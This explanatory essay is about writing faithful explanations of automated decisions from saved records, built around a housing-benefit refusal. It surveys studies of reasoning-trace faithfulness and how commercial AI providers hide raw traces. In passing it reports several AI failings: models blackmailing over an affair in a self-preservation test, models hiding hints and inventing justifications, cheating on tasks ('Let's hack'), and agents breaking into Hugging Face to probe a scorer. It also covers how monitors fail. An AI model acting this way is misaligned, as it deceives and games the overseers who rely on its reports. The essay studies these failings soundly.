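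Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, take the opposite position to Wick and Thompson's. They hold that people will trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning, so the system must write it from the same knowledge it used to solve the problem. They still allow the system to reorganise this material for the reader, and their own system adapted each explanation to what the user knew and wanted.

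The third and fourth premises are the weakest part of Wick and Thompson's case. Experts rebuild their accounts because they have forgotten the details, whereas a program can save its steps. And a human explanation can be clear and convincing without accurately describing what the expert did.

Wick distinguishes world explanations, which are about something outside the program, such as how the heart works, from decision explanations, which are about the steps behind an answer. A rebuilt account can be a good world explanation, but it is misleading when an organisation presents it as a decision explanation. The GDPR requires a decision explanation when it gives people a right to the principles "actually applied".

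The graph model can distinguish the two. Any statement about why the system made its decision should rest only on artefacts with a path of arrows to the outcome. The busy season has no such path, and neither does step 7, which the generator created after the refusal. Step 7 can support a statement about what would have happened without the overtime, but it can't be given as a reason for the decision.

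Rebuilding can also be a useful test. Wick points out that trying to justify a system's rules may turn up exceptions nobody had noticed. A program that tried to justify "overtime recurs" from three payslips, only one of which shows overtime, ought to fail, and a caseworker would then know to check that claim.

### Templates

The simplest generators use templates, which are sentences with blanks that a program fills from the record. Templates work with any record that has a regular structure, including a PROV graph.

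Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems*, produce explanations of several lengths in this mechanical way. Their example is a loan. An applicant earns 5,000 a month and pays 2,000 a month towards debts, so his debt-to-income ratio is 2,000 / 5,000 = 0.40. A rule rejects anyone whose ratio is above about 0.35. The reasoning software saves how it derived each conclusion, and the explanation program can print the result in three ways:

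- The full trace contains both rules, the one that calculates the ratio and the one that rejects the applicant, with all the facts they used.
- The "shallow" explanation contains only the rejection rule and the facts that matched it.
- The "simple" explanation is a single sentence, which gives as the reasons for his ineligibility that the applicant is a person and that his ratio is 0.4.

Each version accurately reflects the saved derivation, but the simple one is a poor explanation. It leaves out the threshold, so the applicant can't tell whether 0.4 is too high or too low, or by how much. It does include that he is a person, because the rule requires it. The program selects facts by their position in the chain and doesn't measure how useful they would be to the applicant.

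Another of the system's formats compares the applicant with someone who got the loan. It lists every difference between them, including their credit scores of 680 and 700. The debt ratio alone caused the rejection, but an applicant who saw that list might well try to improve his credit score.

Templates guarantee that the figures come from the record and that the same record always gives the same text. An organisation can also have a lawyer approve every possible sentence in advance. However, someone has to write the templates and keep them up to date. Moore and Paris object to text written in advance because nobody can ensure that it stays accurate as the system changes. MYCIN largely avoided this problem by attaching its templates to the building blocks of rules, but the resulting English was stilted.

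Templates fail in cases their writers didn't foresee. A refusal template with blanks for the average and the limit would have produced the same letter the housing claimant received, with every blank filled and no warning that something was missing.

### Logic programs with labels

In logic programming, the programmer writes rules, and a program called a solver finds the conclusions consistent with them. The solver doesn't normally report which rules led to which conclusion. *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* (Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz, 2020) presents xclingo, a tool that adds this information. Programmers attach a label in ordinary language to any rule or fact they want to appear in explanations. Once the solver has finished, xclingo builds a tree of the rules behind each conclusion and prints the labels, skipping anything unlabelled.

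Labelling rules therefore selects what appears in an explanation, and skipping unlabelled rules merges steps. In the paper's example, an electric light stays off because a switch was open at the start. After twenty time steps, the program has repeatedly applied the rule "things stay as they are unless something changes them". The programmers left that rule unlabelled, so the explanation of why the light is still off is no longer than it was after one step. Programmers can also store labels separately from the rules and write several sets for different languages, readers or levels of detail. A housing office could have one set for claimants and another for auditors.

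The guarantee is stronger than with templates because each tree is a correct derivation of its conclusion from the rules, although it may include unnecessary steps. But someone has to write the benefit rules as a logic program first, which is difficult for rules that depend on judgement. Choosing the labels also takes skill, as Cabalar and colleagues acknowledge. A label is only text, so a careless one can misdescribe a rule that the solver applied correctly.

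The tool has a further limitation that would matter a great deal in the housing case. The system's assumption could be a rule like this one:

```
recurs :- overtime, not evidence_against.
```

The rule means that overtime recurs if there is overtime and no evidence against its recurring. When xclingo builds a tree, it leaves out every condition that begins with "not", because a full list of everything that didn't happen would swamp the explanation. But here the tree would give the overtime as the only reason for concluding that it recurs, and wouldn't mention the lack of evidence against it. Programmers could prevent this by labelling the rule "overtime assumed to recur, because no document shows otherwise", but they would have to realise in advance that this absence was important.

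### Language models

A language model can write explanations without prepared sentences or a formal version of the rules. An office can give it the record and ask for one sentence for a claimant or a page for an auditor. The model can generalise and reword freely, and it can write about a step that nobody anticipated, which is an advantage in a case like the housing claim.

Writing the different versions is also cheap. Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, had a small model rewrite 59,000 saved reasoning traces in three shorter forms. The first lists the steps with the detours removed. The second keeps only the central idea and the key decisions. The third lists likely mistakes and how to avoid them. Rewriting the whole collection in one form cost at most $26.74, or less than a twentieth of a cent per trace.

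The rewritten traces were meant to help other models solve new problems, and the short versions sometimes did this better than the originals. In one case study, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed all eight attempts at a competition problem without help, and full traces from other problems didn't lead it to the answer. With the third short form, it succeeded in seven of eight attempts. On a set of difficult science questions, the rewritten traces raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 70.7 to 74.7 per cent.

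These results show that a much shorter account can keep what a reader needs for a particular task. They don't show that the rewrites describe the traces accurately, because the researchers scored only the answers to the new problems. A rewrite could misreport how the first model reached its answer and still contain good advice. The first form would also be risky for an audit, since it removes detours like the housing model's remark about last year's payslips.

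A language model on its own doesn't guarantee that the record supports what it writes. It can link every sentence to the record, but the model generates those links too, so they need checking like any other citation. It may also word the same record differently each time, so a lawyer can't approve its sentences in advance. Some of the money saved on writing therefore has to be spent on checking, particularly as models make errors when they summarise.

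An office could limit the risk by dividing the work between ordinary software and the language model. The software would select the artefacts and record which steps it had merged, and the model would write sentences from those artefacts alone. The software would then attach the links and check that every figure in the text matches the record. This check would catch a letter that misstated the average as 2,600, but not one in which "we assumed that your overtime recurs" had become "your overtime recurs", because both versions have the same figures and links.

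## What a summary omits and what it distorts

Software can confirm that the figures in a summary match the record, but not that a reader will understand the decision correctly, because that depends partly on what the summary leaves out and what the reader assumes instead.

### When an omission misleads

An omission is anything in the source that the summary leaves out, while a distortion is a belief the reader takes from the summary that the source does not support. Anyone can find omissions by comparing the two texts, but finding distortions also requires some idea of who will read the summary and what they will conclude from it.

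Every summary omits something, but an omission misleads when the missing step is decisive and the reader would take the account as complete. The housing claimant's letter leaves out the assumption about overtime, and the word "because" suggests that the average was the whole reason for the refusal. A letter that read "We have refused your claim and will send our reasons next week" would have left out far more without misleading her, because she would have known that the reasons were still to come. Leaving out the rule number, 4(a), wouldn't mislead her either, since it has no effect on the outcome.

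A writer can safely leave some decisive steps out of even an account that looks complete. If the system had misread the first payslip as 1,600, the claim would have succeeded, but the letter doesn't need to mention that the system read it correctly, because the claimant will rightly assume so. She will also wrongly assume that the average reflects her ordinary pay. Before leaving out a decisive step, a writer should therefore consider what the reader will assume in its place.

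### Finding the decisive steps

An auditor can alter an input to a calculation and run it again to see whether a different result would have changed the decision. The effect of a sentence written by a language model is harder to test, because the model may reach different decisions from the same starting point, and the sentence may only make one of them more likely.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure how much a sentence in a reasoning trace matters. They delete the sentence and restart the model from that point many times, much as Du and colleagues did, but keep only the runs in which it writes something with a different meaning. They then compare the outcomes with those the model reaches when the sentence is in place:

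> D = Σ p ln(p / q)

Here p is the share of runs that reach a given outcome without the sentence, q is the share with it, and the sum covers all outcomes. If the sentence makes no difference, D is zero. Suppose the housing model refused the claim in 95 per cent of runs that included "overtime treated as recurring" and in 10 per cent of runs without it. Then D = 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.95) + 0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.05), or about 2.4. A sentence that raised the share of refusals from 50 to 54 per cent would score about 0.003.

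A model may write the deleted idea again a few lines later. An auditor who restarted the housing system just before the assumption might see another refusal and conclude that the assumption didn't matter, when the model had made it again. Macar and colleagues deal with this by deleting the idea each time it returns and measuring its effect only in runs where it stays absent.

One study examined traces in which four models threatened to expose a man's affair in a test scenario. Some sentences in the traces were about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The models readily dropped these sentences, and removing them made almost no difference (about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. A summary that gave self-preservation as the motive could quote the trace correctly and still be wrong about what led to the threat.

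Sometimes no single reasoning step determines a model's answer. Macar and colleagues studied 40 multiple-choice questions where a misleading hint had made a model more likely to answer wrongly. For each question, they picked a reasoning trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied longer and longer parts of the trace into a prompt that lacked the hint, and let the model finish. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often in traces written with a hint. A summary could therefore report every step that looks important in such a trace and still omit the main influence on the answer.

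### Losses at saving and at writing

Information about a decision can disappear when the system saves the record, and again when someone writes a summary from it. The housing case has an example of each.

| | Lost when the system saved the record | Lost when someone wrote the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The remark that last year's payslips show no overtime | The assumption that overtime recurs |
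| Can an auditor find it in the record? | No | Yes |
| Can a better summary restore it? | No | Yes |
| How to prevent it | Save more of the reasoning | Choose the contents of the letter more carefully |

Outside evidence can recover only some of the details that weren't saved. If the claimant sends in last year's payslips, the office will learn that she had no overtime then, but not that the model had noted this and counted the overtime anyway. An auditor would want to know that, because a system that disregards contrary evidence in one claim may do the same in others.

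Saving only part of the reasoning can also distort it, even if the saved words are unchanged. Once the remark about last year's payslips was gone, nothing in the record contradicted the rationale "nothing says otherwise". A record is in effect a summary of the full reasoning, so it can mislead in the same ways.

Losing information when the summary is written seems less serious for an auditor, who can recover it from the record. A claimant without access to the record can't recover it, and she can't tell from her letter whether a missing reason is in a file at the office or no longer exists.

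### Five errors to check for

Each of these sentences could appear in a letter about the housing claim and would give the claimant a false idea of the decision.

| Error | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption stated as fact | "Your overtime recurs." | The system only assumed this. |
| A dropped alternative | "Rule 4(b) counts overtime as income." | The rule counts overtime only if it recurs. |
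| Lost uncertainty | "Your income is clearly above the limit." | It is above the limit only if the assumption is right. |
| A tidy order | "We examined your overtime, found that it recurs, and then calculated your average." | The record shows an assumption, with no examination before it. |
| An invented link | "Your pay rose every month, so we treated your overtime as recurring." | Both halves are true, but the recorded reason was different. |

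The invented link is probably the hardest to catch. Her pay did rise every month, with payslips for 1,850, 1,900 and 2,430, and the system did treat the overtime as recurring. A checker who tested each claim separately would pass both. The error is in the word "so", which wrongly presents the first claim as the reason for the second, and only someone who looked up the recorded reason would notice it.

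A readable account has to put things in some order, and readers expect the reasons to come before the conclusion, so a tidy order is difficult to avoid. That order may already be misleading in the trace. Li and colleagues measured model activations and found evidence that models often settle on an answer before they finish writing the deliberation that seems to lead to it.

### From the reasoning trace to the answer

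When a reasoning model gives a short answer after a long trace, it has to leave most of the trace out. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) measured how often one important item, an acknowledgement of a misleading hint, is kept in the answer. The hints were of the same kind as in the hint test. Young took the 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to, and checked the trace and the user-visible answer separately for an acknowledgement.

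| Where the hint was acknowledged | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

An acknowledgement of the hint appeared in the trace in 9,222 cases, and in 3,402 of these (37 per cent) it also appeared in the answer. Someone who reads only the answers will therefore miss most of the acknowledgements. Very few are missing from the traces.

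The share of cases in which the model acknowledged the hint only in its trace ranged from 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93 per cent of its traces and in none of its 819 answers. The kind of hint also mattered. When the hint was a professor's opinion, 58.8 per cent of cases had an acknowledgement in both the trace and the answer, but when it came from unauthorised access to the answer key, 62.7 per cent had one only in the trace.

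The main weakness is that Young counted an acknowledgement whenever a text contained one of a few keywords for that hint, such as "professor" or "leaked". This misses paraphrases. It can also count words unrelated to the hint, because the lists include common ones such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation". These false matches are more likely in a trace of thousands of words than in a short answer, so part of the gap may reflect length. About 6.5 per cent of responses also hit a limit on output length, which may have cut off some answers. Young estimates that this affects the overall shares by at most about 3 percentage points.

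The 55.4 per cent figure also measures omission, but much of that omission would not mislead readers. Young read more than 60 cases and found that the models with the largest gaps mostly answered with a single letter. An answer such as "C" omits the hint, but it also omits everything else, so no reader would mistake it for an explanation.

Some longer answers distorted the model's reasoning. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose between statements about diabetic patients and urinary catheters. Its trace gave a medical reason for option B, but the hint pointed to option D. The answer did not mention the hint and defended D with an argument about dilute urine that was not in the trace, so a reader would conclude that the model had chosen D on medical grounds. By the keyword count, DeepSeek-R1 was one of the two models in the study most open about what influenced them, so even a model that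 usually mentions an influence can sometimes omit it and invent a reason.

An office that takes its rationales from the model's answers may lose these acknowledgements before anyone writes a letter. If the office also saves the traces, an auditor can at least look for the acknowledgements there.

### Asking the model afterwards

An office that kept no trace might try to recover the missing reasons by asking the model why it refused the claim. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether answers to such questions include the real cause.

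Researchers asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and chose 50 questions for which one item almost always appeared. Einstein, for example, was in over 99 per cent of the lists of scientists. They then asked again, but inserted a plausible or extreme reason to leave that item out into the model's reasoning trace. For Einstein, the plausible reason was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. The extreme reason was a tirade about hating humans. They then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item, and a language model judged whether the explanation disclosed the inserted reason. The judge's labels matched the majority view of three human annotators in 93.6 per cent of a sample of 500.

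| Model | Item still listed: no insertion | Item still listed: extreme reason | Item still listed: plausible reason | Extreme reason disclosed | Plausible reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted reasons clearly changed the lists, but the models' explanations seldom included them, except in Qwen3-235B's answers about plausible reasons. They gave other reasons instead. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 explained that its list favoured scientists whose defining work came later in the century.

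One passage of the paper limits the follow-up question to runs in which the item had disappeared, but another applies it to all 30,000 runs with an insertion. If the researchers asked it every time, the disclosure rates include runs in which the item was still on the list and there was no omission to explain. For DeepSeek-R1 with plausible reasons, the true disclosure rate could then be as high as 63 per cent (35.3 / 56.4). With extreme reasons it could be no higher than 7 per cent (5.1 / 73.6), so that rate is low whichever passage is correct.

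A more basic objection is that the models didn't write the inserted text, so their explanations might have left out something that was never their own reason. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences tended to have little effect on a model's decision, while sentences the model could plausibly have written had much more. But this objection can't fully explain the omissions here, because the insertions by Hao and colleagues had very large effects.

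Reasoning that a model did write can also influence its action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different action. Across 396 such pairs, the average probability of the action from the decision that supplied the reasoning was between 0.60 and 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they used. The average for the action from the decision that supplied the prompt was between 0.13 and 0.17.

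A model's list of great scientists is probably easy to influence because the question has no correct answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that models can stay accurate after text is inserted into their reasoning, although the reasoning often becomes much longer while they recover. Predicting whether one month's overtime will recur is more like choosing a great scientist, because the record contains no correct answer for the model to return to.

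The follow-up question is harder to defend as a test of honesty. In the transcripts printed by Hao and colleagues, the instructions told the model that its thinking was private, and the inserted text called the omission "my own decision". Both could encourage the model to withhold the reason. Models are also likely to avoid repeating hateful language in any circumstances, so the plausible reasons are a fairer test than the extreme ones. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes recognise inserted text as not their own, in which case they might be justified in not giving it as their reason.

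In one transcript, though, DeepSeek-R1 clearly still had access to the reason. Its new trace mentioned the inserted hatred, ruled out telling the user about it, and planned a "rational, defensible explanation" instead.

The disclosure rates are therefore a poor guide to how often models misreport reasons they arrived at themselves, but they do show that a model can explain its answer fluently without mentioning text that demonstrably changed it. An office should label any explanation it requests after a decision as a new statement by the model, and shouldn't use it to fill a gap in the record. It should also keep the trace of the reply, since DeepSeek-R1's actual reason appeared there.

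### How well models summarise documents

A model has a simpler task when it summarises a saved record than when it explains its own decision, because it is given all the material. Research on other kinds of document suggests that its summary may still make broader claims than the source supports.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models. They looked for three changes:

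- a statement about a specific or counted group becomes a general one
- a past-tense result becomes a present-tense claim
- a description becomes a recommendation

In one example, the original reported that particular weekly doses of a diabetes drug worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 70B turned this into a statement that the drug is effective and safe for young people with the disease.

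The researchers checked how often broad conclusions appeared in summaries of 100 medical abstracts and in the abstracts themselves. Depending on the prompt, broad conclusions were 56 to 73 percentage points more common in LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries than in the originals, and 45 to 60 points more common in ChatGPT-4o's. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals in how often they contained one. The researchers also compared summaries of full articles by three of the GPT and DeepSeek models with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion (the chance that it appears divided by the chance that it doesn't) were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

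Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's excess of broad conclusions rose from 26 to 67 percentage points, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. A model's summary therefore still needs checking even when the model has been told to be accurate. Setting the models to produce less varied text did help.

These figures need care because the newest models in the study date from early 2025 and the criteria are strict. A change from "was associated" to "is associated" counts as an overgeneralisation even when the broader claim is true, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were justified. A change of tense may be harmless in science writing, but in the housing case it would settle the disputed question. "Your pay included overtime in one month" is a fact about a payslip, while "You work overtime"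 comes close to stating that the overtime recurs.

The effect of such a sentence also depends on who reads it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) studied general statements that give no quantity, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", in *Generics in science communication*. They warn that these statements can prompt overgeneralisation, especially when audiences interpret them differently. A caseworker with the payslips on her screen may read "You work overtime" as shorthand for one month's figure, but a tribunal member who has only the letter may think it describes the claimant's job.

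*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The documents included science papers, news reports and EU laws. Raters, who didn't know which summaries came from people, still ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66 to 90 per cent of cases. On five-point scales, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for how informative they were and how well they matched the source. But summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than human ones for coherence.

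That combination makes a benefits letter hard to check, because a smooth text gives little sign of where it departs from the record. Liu and colleagues say that subtle errors such as changed quantities, reversed causes and misordered events remain hard to detect and are common in claims that require reasoning or synthesis. The link between overtime and refusal is such a claim.

The comparison probably overstates somewhat how well people summarize, because many of the human summaries came from experts or professional writers. A caseworker with forty letters to send might not do as well. The models also followed the source's order more closely, which could help in an audit-level explanation, where rearranging the steps can hide how one led to another.

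### Whether true artefacts guarantee a true summary

The case for writing explanations from a record can rest on a simple argument:

1. Every artefact in the record is true.
2. Every statement in the summary follows from the artefacts it is linked to.
3. Whatever follows from true statements is true.
4. So every statement in the summary is true.
5. So the summary gives a true account of the decision.

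The fourth line follows from the premises, but the first premise is ambiguous. Calling an artefact true can mean that the record preserves it accurately or that its content is correct. The rationale "nothing says otherwise" is true only in the first sense, so a writer can report it only as the system's stated reason. The second premise is hard to satisfy, as the overgeneralised science summaries show, though careful checking could satisfy it.

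The argument fails at the fifth line even if the first four hold. Every statement in the claimant's letter is true, yet she still has a false belief about why she lost. A defender could add a premise that the summary includes every decisive step the reader would otherwise make a false assumption about. This premise would have required her letter to mention the overtime. The argument would then support a narrower conclusion, that the summary gives a fair account of the record.

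The summary may still give an unfair account of the decision, because a record can be a misleading selection of true items. Later discoveries can overturn a judgement about evidence, though not the arithmetic that 6,180 / 3 is 2,060. Each saved payslip is accurate, but together they make the overtime assumption look more reasonable than it would alongside the evidence the system left out.

Even a careful writer can make a false claim when working from an incomplete record. Suppose a caseworker wants to warn a claimant that the evidence was thin and writes, "Your last three payslips were the only evidence we had about your overtime." A colleague who checked this against the record would probably approve it, because the record contains nothing else about overtime. But the trace included a remark about last year's payslips, which the record omits, so the sentence is false. The caseworker can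 safely write only that the record contains no other evidence, because the system may have had evidence that it did not save.

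## Reasoning summaries in commercial AI models

Several of the largest AI companies no longer let customers read a model's reasoning trace. They provide either a reasoning summary, which is a shortened version written by another model, or nothing. An office that uses these companies' models therefore can't keep the original trace, even if it saves everything it receives.

### What each provider shows

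A customer's software sends requests to a commercial model and receives replies through an application programming interface (API). As of November 2026, Anthropic's documentation of the feature, *Thinking*, describes two main options for Claude models, which are to include a summary of the reasoning in the reply or to return an empty field. Newer models return the empty field unless the customer asks for a summary, and no setting returns the raw reasoning trace. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Some models also write short progress notes for a person watching them work, but customers receive only a summary of those too.

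Each reply also carries an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer's software sends it back unchanged with later requests, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. If the housing system ran on Claude, the office might have the remark about last year's payslips in its files without being able to read it. An auditor couldn't count on Anthropic's systems to decrypt the copy years later either, because only the model that wrote it and certain others can use it. The auditor could ask Claude to repeat its reasoning in an answer, but the API might refuse the request. Even if the API allowed it, the answer might leave out the real reason, as Hao and colleagues found that models' explanations often do.

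These rules can change within a year or two. Anthropic said in its October 2025 documentation that an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still returned its full reasoning. Customers who needed full reasoning from Claude 4 models could contact the sales team.

OpenAI doesn't show customers the raw trace of its commercial models either. According to its June 2026 guide, *Reasoning models*, customers receive a summary only if they ask for it, and some may have to verify their organisation first. Customers can set the summary to "concise" or "detailed" where the model supports these, or to "auto", which selects the most detailed summary available. They can also request an encrypted copy of the reasoning to send back later.

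A summary setting can stop working without warning. In spring 2026, a customer reported in the OpenAI developer forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* that the "concise" setting had started returning empty summaries on three models. The models' replies otherwise arrived normally, with no error message. Another participant reproduced the fault and noticed that OpenAI's guide and technical reference gave conflicting information about which models supported the setting. An office that relied on concise summaries could have gone weeks without noticing that its records contained no reasoning.

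Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) report in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that Google similarly no longer returns the reasoning trace as plain text and instead sends an encrypted block.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its whole trace. Some companies also show raw traces to customers who use their models over the internet. Chen and colleagues, who built the tool for diagnosing errors in long traces, list DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as examples.

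OpenAI has released open-weight models called gpt-oss. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI says the people who run the model can use the trace for analysis and safety research but should not show it to end users, because it might contain harmful content or reveal instructions the operator meant to keep private. OpenAI recommends giving users a summary from a second model that blocks anything harmful.

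The guide also defines a reply format with separate fields for the summary and the raw trace. A housing office that ran gpt-oss could therefore save both and give its auditor the trace without showing it to every claimant. The auditor would need the trace because, in Young's tests, the larger gpt-oss model never acknowledged a hint in its answers, though it usually did in its traces.

### The argument for hiding the trace

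OpenAI made the main argument in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). With one step that the company leaves implicit, it runs as follows:

1. Reasoning models often state their plans openly in their traces. Some wrote "Let's hack" before cheating on a task, and a second model that read the traces could flag the cheating.
2. An unrestricted trace may contain text that breaks the company's own policies, so a company that showed it to users would come under pressure to make it look better.
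3. Training a model to write a more acceptable trace doesn't stop most of the misbehaviour, and it can teach the model to hide its intentions.
4. A separate model can write an acceptable version for users without changing the original.
5. So companies should show users that version and leave the trace unrestricted for those who monitor the model.

OpenAI tested the claim about training, so it is one of the better-supported steps in the argument. The step about pressure is an implicit prediction about how companies behave. Showing a trace affects a model only if the company then trains the model on how the trace looks, and the company could choose not to. However, a company whose product displays something offensive will want to fix it quickly, and training is an obvious way to do that.

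Anthropic's arrangement is consistent with this argument, because a model that never receives the summary has no opportunity to adjust its reasoning to it. But Anthropic's stated reason for showing summaries is "preventing misuse".

Even if the argument is sound, it only justifies hiding the trace from end users, because it depends on someone else reading the original. An auditor who reads the trace confidentially after the decision is made creates little pressure to make future traces look better. A housing office could reasonably cite the argument for giving claimants a summary, but a provider needs another reason to withhold the trace from the office and its auditor.

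Hiding traces also removes only one of the pressures that make them less informative. OpenAI was already hiding its commercial models' traces from users when it found that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reports that a technique that improved Astra's performance also makes it reveal less of its thinking. According to the business site Inc. Russia, OpenAI's researchers studied its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that the models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps. They linked this to the models' growing ability, their design, training methods and attempts to save computing power.

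Providers have a financial reason to shorten traces, regardless of who reads them. According to Inc. Russia, a fairly small model with a long trace can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, which becomes expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

### Misuse and copying

The gpt-oss guide describes the concern about misuse more concretely. A model may write something dangerous while working on a problem and leave it out of the answer, so filtering only the answer wouldn't protect users who could also read the trace. This is a serious concern for a chatbot that anyone can ask about weapons, but much less so for a system that reads payslips.

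Providers also want to stop competitors from copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive computer security in which models trained on exact reasoning traces outperformed those trained on high-level summaries. A provider that publishes its traces may therefore be helping its competitors.

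The experiment also implies that the summaries lack something useful. It doesn't show how much an auditor loses, because learning to write code from a trace is a different task from checking one decision. For example, a remark in a trace about last year's payslips could change the result of an appeal, even though it would teach a competitor's model almost nothing.

EU data protection law lets an authority or court examine material that a company claims is a trade secret. But the office that must explain a commercial model's decision can't read the model's reasoning trace, so the authority might have to get it from the provider, if the provider still has it in readable form.

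### What customers and researchers lose

Providers charge for text by the token, a unit that is often shorter than a word. An example in OpenAI's guide has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are hidden reasoning. The customer pays for all of them but can read only 162, or about 14 per cent. Anthropic also charges for the full reasoning, even when the customer gets an empty field in its place.

O'Shei objects that users pay for the hidden reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an automated system did. The complaint about payment is fairly weak, because the hidden reasoning still improves the answer the customer is buying. O'Shei makes a stronger case that users need the trace, since it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following its orders, and someone who sees this may be able to stop the agent before it does damage. A housing office also has to defend its refusals,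 which it can't do without seeing the reasoning behind them.

Outside researchers usually have to work with the summaries too. Chen and colleagues' tool can check the steps in a summary, though in less detail than those in a raw trace. Relying on summaries limits the hint test more, because when a summary doesn't mention the hint, a researcher can't tell whether the reasoning model or the summariser left it out. Young compared traces with answers in open-weight models. Commercial models may behave differently, and outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison on them.

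### How well the summaries match the reasoning

Anthropic says that summarisation preserves the key ideas of Claude's thinking. Customers can't check this, because they would need the trace to do so.

Panfilov and colleagues report that the full reasoning is more detailed than the summaries customers receive. Any summary is less detailed than its source, and this finding doesn't show whether the missing detail mattered or whether the summaries distorted the parts they kept.

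If the housing model wrote that the overtime "probably recurs" and the summariser dropped "probably", the office would save a more certain rationale than the model gave. A caseworker who copied it into a letter would repeat the error with no way to discover it.

The summaries are written in a style that readers could easily take for the reasoning model's own words. For example, OpenAI's guide shows a first-person summary of a model's reasoning about the capital of France, which describes wanting to add a hint of the city's charm while keeping the answer brief. An office that saves such text should label it as a summary and record which setting produced it, so that auditors don't treat it as a quotation.

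### Who counts as an auditor

At present, the provider usually decides who may read any reasoning traces it keeps for auditors. An investigation in August 2026 shows what outsiders can learn when a provider gives them access.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and raw reasoning from one agent's run, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for one another.

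Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that the reviewers looked for the agents' motives in their traces. The agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Either aim could have led to the same break-in, so a list of the agents' actions might not have shown which one they had. Some agents had other reasons for joining, such as finding the solution to a specific task or obtaining login details.

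A summary of each run might have mentioned a motive, but the reviewers would have had to trust the summariser's wording on the point they were investigating. OpenAI's usual summariser also blocks harmful content, so it might remove a plan to break into a company.

Even with access to the raw traces, the reviewers faced transcripts so long that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the reasoning of the agents under investigation often swayed this analysis.

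A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a similar problem. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as a monitor, missed 19 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the actions and 51 per cent when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI's published account of the test doesn't give the number of cases or explain the increase, so the exact figures deserve caution. Still, an auditor would be wise to form a view of what a system did before reading its reasons.

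OpenAI also controlled the terms of METR's investigation. It limited the scope to a fixed period around the attack and gave the reviewers six days on its premises. It could redact any non-public information, although METR states that the report notes any redaction that removed something important to the conclusions. OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the traces, so METR had to paraphrase others. Readers of the published report therefore depend partly on summaries again, though these were written by reviewers who had seen the originals.

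OpenAI also set conditions for the UK institute, temporarily asking it to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

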